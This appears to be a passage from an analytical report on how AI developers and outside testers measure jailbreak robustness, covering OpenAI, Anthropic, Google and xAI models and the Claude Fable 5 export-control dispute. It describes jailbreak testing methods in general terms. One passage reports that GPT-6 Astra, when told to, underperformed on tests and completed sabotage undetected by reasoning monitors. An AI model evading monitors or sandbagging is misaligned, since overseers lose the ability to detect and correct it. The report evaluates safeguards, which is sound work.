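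In April 2025 OpenAI gave a more specific figure for the monitor that screened biological requests to its models o3 and o4-mini. Red-teamers had spent about a thousand hours on the models and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor missed four of these conversations, a recall of 98.7 per cent.

OpenAI added that the simulation left out attackers who try a new approach after a block, and that the company relied on human monitoring to deal with them. This is a large omission, because if each attempt had an independent 1.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 53 attempts. The comparable real-world figure would be the share of harmful conversations that the monitor catches, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many the monitor missed.

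### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as a family of three models, of which Sol is the largest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the models' safeguards the company's "most robust yet". It reports that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip. This figure measures effort, not how often the safeguards fail, and its value as evidence depends on how good the search was.

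OpenAI did publish results for the best jailbreak the search produced, which it tested on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so this attack, unlike those on Claude Opus 4, barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker could solve 10.0 per cent. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, this fell to 0 per cent.

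The zero applies to one attack, which the engineers already knew about when they made the repair. OpenAI's broader aim was for attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak. But the UK's AI Security Institute, which had more access than a real attacker has, found universal jailbreaks in every round of cybersecurity testing, often within hours.

The system card also reports that the whole monitoring system had a recall of 94.8 per cent for biology and 80.6 per cent for cybersecurity. OpenAI built the test from borderline or plausibly dangerous cases in real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in production. The biology figure is lower than the 98.7 per cent for o3 and o4-mini, but the test sets differ too much to show that monitoring got worse. The system missed about one in five of the cybersecurity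 cases OpenAI wanted it to catch. This result is unusually unflattering for a developer's own launch document, and OpenAI's candour makes it more useful than another near-perfect score.

OpenAI also wrote that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It expected to block some harmless users and gave them a way to retry on a less capable model. Readers cannot calculate how much the tenfold increase reduces risk without knowing how many harmful requests still get through.

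Sol's refusal scores, which cover the model without its classifiers, vary greatly with the choice of prompts. In July, Sol scored 98.1 per cent on cybersecurity prompts from real traffic and 99.8 per cent on synthetic ones. In September, OpenAI reported that the same model refused only 59 per cent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests. Both results can be correct, but anyone who saw only the July scores would have badly misjudged how the model behaves under attack.

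### A forecast that could be scored

The GPT-5.6 system card also contains a numerical forecast of how often Sol will produce disallowed content after release. Such forecasts are rare among safeguard claims. OpenAI took past conversations between users and the previous model, GPT-5.5, removed the last reply and had Sol write a new one. An automated system then labelled the new replies. OpenAI used these labels to estimate, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol would break its harassment policy. It also predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies.

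To test how reliable the method was, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own past replies and compared the results with the model's actual behaviour. The results were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare behaviour. This test checks how realistic the simulation is, but not whether the forecast for a new model comes true.

The test population is ordinary ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, so the forecast covers the model's everyday failures but not determined attackers. An advantage of the forecast is that OpenAI can check it by counting violations after release. OpenAI had made similar forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the time it could have scored them, it had changed its methods so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future.

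### The newest claims

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates at its highest level of cybersecurity danger. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on the same jailbreak tests where Sol had refused 59 per cent. Astra's failure rate of 8.5 per cent was therefore about a fifth of Sol's 41 per cent. The tests again used OpenAI's own collection of attacks, and the score covers only the model's refusals.

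OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra claims that the model is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks", but also reports that another safeguard, monitoring the reasoning the model writes before it acts, got weaker. Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. No published figure combines the gain in jailbreak robustness with the decline in monitoring quality.

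SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested one layer of GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards before the model's release on 17 November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, and it refused less often than earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in that test.

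Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Testing only the product would therefore have given a perfect score on this task and missed the failure of the model's own refusals. Anyone who then got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. SecureBio found the problem before release, and the finding led to a repair, so it cannot count against the safeguards that customers received.

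In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, from the generation before Gemini 4, Google DeepMind identified weapons-related scenarios in which the model could help someone cause severe damage. It then used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists' judgement to estimate the expected harm. These estimates are not based on a test population, and the company calls them "highly uncertain" because so little historical data exists. It uses them to decide which scenarios deserve attention first. Such estimates could be checked only against severe attacks that people carried out with the model's help, or against a long period without any.

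## What outside testers found

When developers test their own safeguards, they choose the attacks, the standard for success and when to stop. Outside testers can make some of these choices, and they have less reason to want a good result. However, they usually get less time with a model than its developer, and many depend on the developer for access.

### Minutes and hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of testing. The Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. These jailbreaks worked across a range of malicious requests, and the prohibited information they produced was about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

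The Institute also recorded how long its experts needed to break each system's safeguards, because a test that every system fails cannot separate strong safeguards from weak ones. In one comparison, the experts tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes to break because a publicly known vulnerability still worked. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

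Two systems are too few to establish a trend. Much of the ratio comes from the first developer's failure to block a known attack, and the experts might have needed hours there too if the developer had blocked it. But the testers had probably become more skilled by the second test, and if so, the ratio understates the improvement. The experts still needed only about one working day to break the stronger system. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer, and it cautions that getting an answer from a model does not show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

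Biological misuse is also one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. The Institute often found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas, and basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Even within a single area, safeguards had gaps, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A developer's claim about its biological safeguards is therefore weak evidence of how well the rest of the product is protected.

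More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack contest, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. The Institute attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

The trends report does not name the two systems, so readers cannot compare the 10 minutes or the seven hours with anything the developers had claimed. OpenAI's system cards allow that comparison because they describe the Institute's tests of named models.

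### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) claims that with the biological safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". It also accepts that someone might find an unknown universal jailbreak after release. OpenAI judged this risk small enough because such a jailbreak would be hard to find, and because OpenAI could ban people who tried and expected to fix any jailbreak that became public.

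The Institute had tested the safeguards in four rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. It started with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards, and found seven universal attacks, which testers later reproduced on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the Institute the updated system. At publication, OpenAI had no result from the Institute on how long it would take to find a new attack.

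Other outside testers had less success. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of defence but not all. It judged the model more resistant to biological jailbreaks than others it had similarly tested, but warned that the defence relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could be a single point of failure. Sixteen specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

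None of these findings refutes the claim about severe harm, because in OpenAI's threat model an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months, and the testers showed only that it would answer. But "cannot" is much stronger than this evidence supports, and the card's discussion of remaining risk is more accurate.

The work continued until GPT-5's release in August. By then the Institute had sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI reports that the Institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got a real attacker banned, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for the Institute's testers.

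OpenAI had separately tested its enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic to its reviewers, who banned every tester active in that period. The result is encouraging, but red-teamers send many harmful requests in a short time, and someone who spread the same questions over several accounts and months would be harder to spot.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for a different kind of weakness in the released product. It found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The flaws put users at risk but did not help anyone misuse the model. CAISI at first wrongly thought nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with an attack on the AI model that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

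### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) announces the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". It also reports that the Institute developed a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify whether the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

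The card gives no matching figure for the previous model, so the six hours do not contradict this comparison with earlier models. The model's score for correctly handling cyber prompts from real traffic fell from 96.4 to 92.8 per cent, so at least one layer had become weaker. The similar times of six hours in cybersecurity and seven in biology do not mean that the two sets of safeguards were about equally strong, because the systems, the requests and the testers' access all differed.

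A more important claim in the card is the finding by OpenAI's internal safety advisers that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This finding applied to the final setup, which the Institute could not check. OpenAI reports that this setup blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external red-teaming campaigns. That is evidence about attacks OpenAI already knew of, and the Institute had just shown that an expert could produce a new one in six hours.

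Three months later, the Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones it had heard about before launch. Four private red-teaming organisations had also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings. The Institute still expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

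Testers have since automated part of the search for attacks, so hours of expert time no longer capture all the effort behind a jailbreak.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

The Institute's tests differ between models, which makes companies hard to compare. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks on models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,500 jailbreaks built from 67 components, most of which were adapted from public sources. A program made 1,000 of the jailbreaks by combining components at random. One experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500, favouring components that tend to work.

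The test set had 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical questions that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were more general but openly harmful. Running everything on every model would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on half, they ran all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75 per cent) in at least one area.

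| Model | Developer | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert-guided jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost an attacker with FAR.AI's tools an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three quarters of the expert's jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tailored them to any model.

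A general claim that Grok 4.5 improved on its predecessor, Grok 4.3, could mislead. The expert-guided set contained ten universal jailbreaks for biology that worked against Grok 4.3 and none that worked against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more in total against Grok 4.5.

An AI model graded the answers, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The grader counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes, so the totals are probably too low. It missed the most in biology, about a third of successes, compared with 11 per cent in cybersecurity, so a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in cybersecurity. The misses must be spread unevenly across jailbreaks, because ten cleared the bar on Grok 4.3.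 If the grader missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even one that worked on all 72 biological requests would score only 67 per cent, which is below the bar.

Grading errors are very unlikely to explain the gap between the companies. The setup also did not favour Fable 5 and Sol, the two newest models with no universal jailbreaks. In the first stage they ran at a medium reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak than the high setting used for Grok and Gemini. A more serious limitation is that nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so the counts do not measure how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

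FAR.AI has interests of its own. It had tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, one of the companies it ranks, and it uses the leaderboard to promote a minimum standard that it wrote.

### Opposite results on the same models

The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI found none in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute's GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every query in the set, and FAR.AI would have accepted one that worked on three quarters, so a lower threshold at the Institute does not explain the difference for that model.

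The attacks explain more of the difference in results. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts to the model's responses, because using them across so many jailbreaks and requests would have cost too much. The Institute's experts could change their approach after each failure, and in the GPT-5.6 tests they could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' results. The safeguards may also have differed, because the Institute tested versions that OpenAI was still repairing, while FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 about two months after its release.

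Fixed attacks also failed against many academic defences that adaptive attacks later defeated. FAR.AI's results of zero for four of the models therefore show only that combinations of mostly public methods, used without feedback, were not enough against them. Timm and colleagues also say that meeting their standard does not make a model secure. The results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more conclusive, because a safeguard that fails against cheap, fixed attacks will also fail against an attacker who can adapt.

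### Three generations of Claude

Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards the strongest it had ever applied to a model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in either Fable 5 or the model before it, Opus 4.8, so its test doesn't show which had stronger safeguards. Two other testers did find a difference between the two models.

0DIN runs a bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities and tries its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last count is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing.

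The fall from 91 to 11 supports Anthropic's claim, but it is hard to say how strongly. Hall does not say how large the catalogue was, what counted as a success or how much of the catalogue 0DIN had run on Fable 5 when access ended. The jailbreaks were already known, so part of the fall may come from fixes for those particular attacks, which would not help against new ones. 0DIN sells a scanner that tests models against such catalogues, and advertises it in the post. It therefore has a reason to stress that old jailbreaks still work, although it also credits Anthropic with clear progress.

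The second test is Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. An AI model without safety restrictions wrote attacks for 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults to malware. An attack counted as a success if at least four of five other AI models judged the answer harmful. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then added Fable 5.1 some months later. All three models faced an adaptive search, which revised its prompts in response to the model's answers, and a single attempt at persuasion without feedback.

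| Share of attacks that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of attack | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts the model answered | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Single attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Single attempt, counting only attempts the model answered | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Cybersecurity requests, both kinds | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
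| Child-safety requests, both kinds | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |

Fable 5 again did better than Opus 4.8, with by far the largest gap in cybersecurity. Much of its lead under adaptive search came from answering less often. It returned an answer to 56 per cent of all attempts, compared with 91 per cent for Opus 4.8, and the two models were about equally easy to break when they did answer. This matters to someone studying the models themselves, but the rates over all attempts are the better guide for judging the product, because an attempt that gets no answer can't produce a harmful one.

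The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst overall. Part of the reason may be that Franco tested it with a newer attacker model than the one used on the other two. Franco argues that this cannot explain the whole result, because Fable 5.1 was harder to break than Fable 5 on child-safety requests. He stands by the finding that Fable 5.1 did worse, but not by the size of the difference. The difference is largest for single-attempt attacks, where the change of attacker could matter a good deal because success depends entirely on how well the attacker writes one prompt. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would show how much the change mattered.

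The percentages also depend on how many of the five judges must agree. The overall rate for Fable 5 is 4.45 per cent if one vote is enough and 0.82 per cent if all five are needed. Fable 5 does best at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 when only one or two votes are needed. Franco read a small sample of the answers and found the panel's verdicts sound, but nobody has checked a larger sample by hand. Franco's laboratory built the attack software, so it benefits when the software appears to work.

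These results are consistent with Anthropic's report that a contractor found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 in 74 hours. Franco's software wrote a separate attack for each request, so its 1,282 successes against Fable 5.1 do not show that any single method works on all requests. Franco also did not model the deployed product's filters and monitoring, which would lower the success rates. The categories are also very broad, and many of the successes involve fraud, insults or psychological manipulation rather than the weapons and cyberattacks that Anthropic's strictest safeguards are meant to stop.

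### What outside tests miss

Most of these tests were short. FAR.AI had 40 hours with ChatGPT agent, 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 partway through, and Franco dropped a third kind of attack on Fable 5.1 because of its cost. A popular model's users can together spend far more time on it in a single day. A short test that finds a jailbreak is still good evidence, but finding none is weak evidence of what people will discover over several months.

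The testers' skill and access make the safeguards look weaker than they would in ordinary use. Few people who want to misuse a model have the Institute's experience, and none can normally read the safety monitor's reasoning. The six hours for GPT-5.5 is therefore not an estimate of how long a typical attacker would need. But expertise matters mainly for finding a jailbreak, since other people can copy it once someone posts it.

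Outsiders also tend to test a version that customers never use. When they find a flaw before release, the developer fixes it, and the fixed version may be released with less outside testing than the one that failed. GPT-5.5 is the clearest example. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new automated searches, but neither measures how long an outside expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

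The testers with the deepest access often do not control how their results reach the public. The Institute did not name the models in its trend comparison, and the accounts used here of its work on ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI. The company gave a figure of six hours for jailbreaking GPT-5.5, but for GPT-5.6 it wrote only that the Institute often developed jailbreaks "within hours", so readers cannot tell whether the newer safeguards took longer to break.

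## The Claude Fable 5 case, June 2026 onwards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It withdrew the model three days later because the US government had imposed an export control in response to a reported jailbreak. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with a new classifier. The dispute forced the company to explain publicly how serious it thought the jailbreak was, which developers rarely have to do when testers report findings privately.

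Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It put Fable 5 on general sale with extra classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic reports in the launch system card that the model without safeguards wrote a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 88.4 per cent of trials on flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

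When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, most of Anthropic's products send it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 therefore gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, but this is true only if the classifiers catch the requests. On one exploit-writing benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody in those runs was trying to evade the classifiers, and 27 turns may be enough for the model to do part of the work before being flagged.

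### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic's main claim was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which the system card defines as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. The tests behind the claim had different targets.

| Test | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
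| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, nothing universal |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step work |

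The 1,000 hours therefore come from attacks on a different model, which had the same classifier but its own version of the probe. There was much less evidence on Fable 5. Bounty participants also faced limits that a real attacker could avoid. They could not automate attacks through the API or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic disclosed this in the card, but the 1,000-hour figure circulated without these details.

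Trajectory Labs had developed its Firefox jailbreak against an earlier version of the safeguards, then spent five days making it work against the launch version. This suggests that Anthropic's late changes made attacks harder, but not that they stopped a determined specialist.

The card also contains a forecast that is easier to test than Anthropic's warning that universal jailbreaks would eventually turn up. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though it did not expect them to be perfect.

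According to the UK AI Security Institute's interim findings, its testers had a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as how to find and exploit software flaws. About two days later, they had extended it to sessions where the model used tools over several turns and sometimes took several malicious steps in a row. They could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5.

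It is unclear whether the forecast failed, because Anthropic had not said whether a single prohibited answer would count as a failure of the classifiers or only a complete long attack. The classifiers let through a prohibited answer after a few hours, but no complete long attack succeeded during a test that was shorter than the forecast period. Counting only complete long attacks fits the design better, because Anthropic had weighted the classifiers' training towards long tasks, which it considered the main route to widespread abuse.

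The Institute warned that its testing window was short and that it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It said the times did not measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards are relative to others, so they cannot be compared with the six hours it needed for GPT-5.5. On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) nevertheless listed the Institute among the testers whose work showed the safeguards to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model".

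Other results partly support that comparison. The automated attacker completed 5 per cent of its tasks against Fable 5, 57 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent against Opus 4.7, but all three are Anthropic's own models. An outside partner that Anthropic does not name found Fable 5 the most robust model it had tested, but it used only single requests and 30 public jailbreaks. Tests with fixed lists of this kind have repeatedly overstated the strength of academic defences. FAR.AI's later comparison was also inconclusive, because it found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or in OpenAI's two models.

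### From a public post to an export control

After the independent hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic's spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing biological weapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. The company argued that the hacker had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, and that the separate classifiers were still working.

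If that account is right, only the less important of the two layers had failed. But the spokesperson's definition of a jailbreak is much narrower than the system card's. There, Anthropic counted two jailbreaks in the public bounty, even though both involved the bounty's simpler tasks, which had plausible defensive uses. By 30 June, Anthropic was again using the term more broadly, describing the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. The two definitions therefore give different jailbreak counts for the same month.

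Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department responded on 12 June by barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

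Accounts of what led to the order differ. CNAS describes jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, and says the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's statement mentions one potential jailbreak, for which the government had offered only verbal evidence, and says the order arrived at 5.21 pm without details of the security concern.

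### How serious the Amazon finding was

CNAS quotes the administration as calling the finding a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". This wording describes the source but leaves open how serious the finding was. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on the model's ability to write proofs of concept, short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams routinely write these to understand and repair flaws, but the programs can also give attackers a starting point.

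Anthropic first said that the technique had revealed a small number of minor flaws that were already publicly known. That statement did not mention the demonstration code, which the company acknowledged in its fuller account on 30 June. By then it had tested other models on the same problems. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models.

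This is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have obtained from Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped pioneer bug bounties, read the report after Anthropic showed it to her. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If those flaws were easy to find, strong and weak models would perform alike on them. A test on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find would have been more informative, but Anthropic does not describe one.

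Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. In her view, they had asked Fable 5 to find a bug, fix it and test the fix, which is ordinary defensive work. She also reports that Fable 5 had refused a more direct request to look for security problems in the same code. The researchers therefore obtained, at least in part, something the safeguard was meant to stop. Her argument is mostly about the separate question of whether the safeguard should have been designed to stop it.

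Moussouris's reading deserves weight because she appears to be the only outside expert who had seen the paper, but Anthropic chose her. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the order. By her account, her colleagues had not read the paper, so their number is better evidence of how the profession values such models than of how severe this jailbreak was.

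Few disputed that the technique was easy. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it amounted to a three-word request, and that Moussouris thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, was more critical, describing Fable 5 as the "supposed safe version" of Anthropic's restricted model and writing that someone had got round the restriction within days. Schneier was judging whether the safeguard had failed, while Moussouris and Anthropic considered what the failure let through.

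CNAS called the severity of this jailbreak contested and took no side. Its analyst Ben Hayum argued that all models are fundamentally vulnerable to jailbreaks, so the government should ask how much risk each one creates. He wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce a reported attack and its variants and test them on models from across the industry. In this case the developer did most of that work itself, after the order took effect.

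### The return on 1 July

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The trade press article *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the figure, but Anthropic made the measurement itself. The company does not give the number of trials or any result for variants of the technique.

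Even if the figure is exact, it is hard to tell from it how much the repair reduced risk. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If the company was right that the jailbreak was harmless, blocking it prevented almost no harm. The repair was much more useful if the technique could have drawn more dangerous help from Fable 5, but in that case the comparison with weaker models had missed the main risk.

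Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only make the model less useful for defence. The 99 per cent figure counts against the first prediction. Anthropic at least partly conceded the second when it said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris titled her 2 July post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

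According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If this is accurate, the department's own technical staff thought highly even of the safeguards in place when it issued the order. Their judgement would be more convincing with a published account of what CAISI tested.

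### The safety margin

Anthropic explains the Amazon case partly by its "safety margin", its term for requests that it deliberately blocks even though they are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In early July, Anthropic published four categories of request to show what it wants its classifiers to block. They should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging power and water systems. They should also block high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits, which professional testers do every day but which closely resembles an attack. Low-risk dual-use work includes finding flaws that other available models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction, which accounts for most of the margin. The classifiers block benign work, such as debugging, only by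 mistake.

Anthropic classes the Amazon technique as a jailbreak that reaches only into the margin, where the user gets something the company never considered very dangerous. Most of the report fits that description, since other models could find the same flaws. The demonstration code is harder to classify, because Anthropic also says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits and counts exploit development as high risk. A short program that proves a flaw exists can be used to test a repair or as the first stage of an attack. Anthropic settled the question by pointing out that weaker models could write the same program. This is evidence about the consequences of the jailbreak, but not about whether the classifier worked as intended.

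A wide margin also distorts any simple count of jailbreaks. Two developers might protect equally well against ransomware, but if one also blocks a lot of ordinary security work, its users will find many more ways around its blocks, most of them trivial. Counting these would penalise the more cautious developer, which is a good reason to grade jailbreaks as well as count them.

### The draft severity scale

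Anthropic is developing its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The July draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if there is no quick fix, but may not lower it.

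CNAS proposed four axes of its own a few days earlier. The two schemes overlap but do not match.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different tasks the technique works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works in long sessions as well as single questions | No separate axis | Depth |
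| How much effort and skill an attack takes once the technique is known | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How easily other people can obtain the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |

The depth axis would have been useful for the UK AI Security Institute's result, in which the jailbreak worked well on single questions but only partly on longer tasks. Anthropic's draft could capture that difference only indirectly, through capability gain or breadth.

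Capability gain matters most in Anthropic's scheme. If a jailbreak scores zero on it, the assessor stops and records CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's findings, the Amazon technique would be rated CJS-0, even though it was easy to use and, after the press coverage, easy to find. The draft's present-day Log4Shell example scores zero for the same reason.

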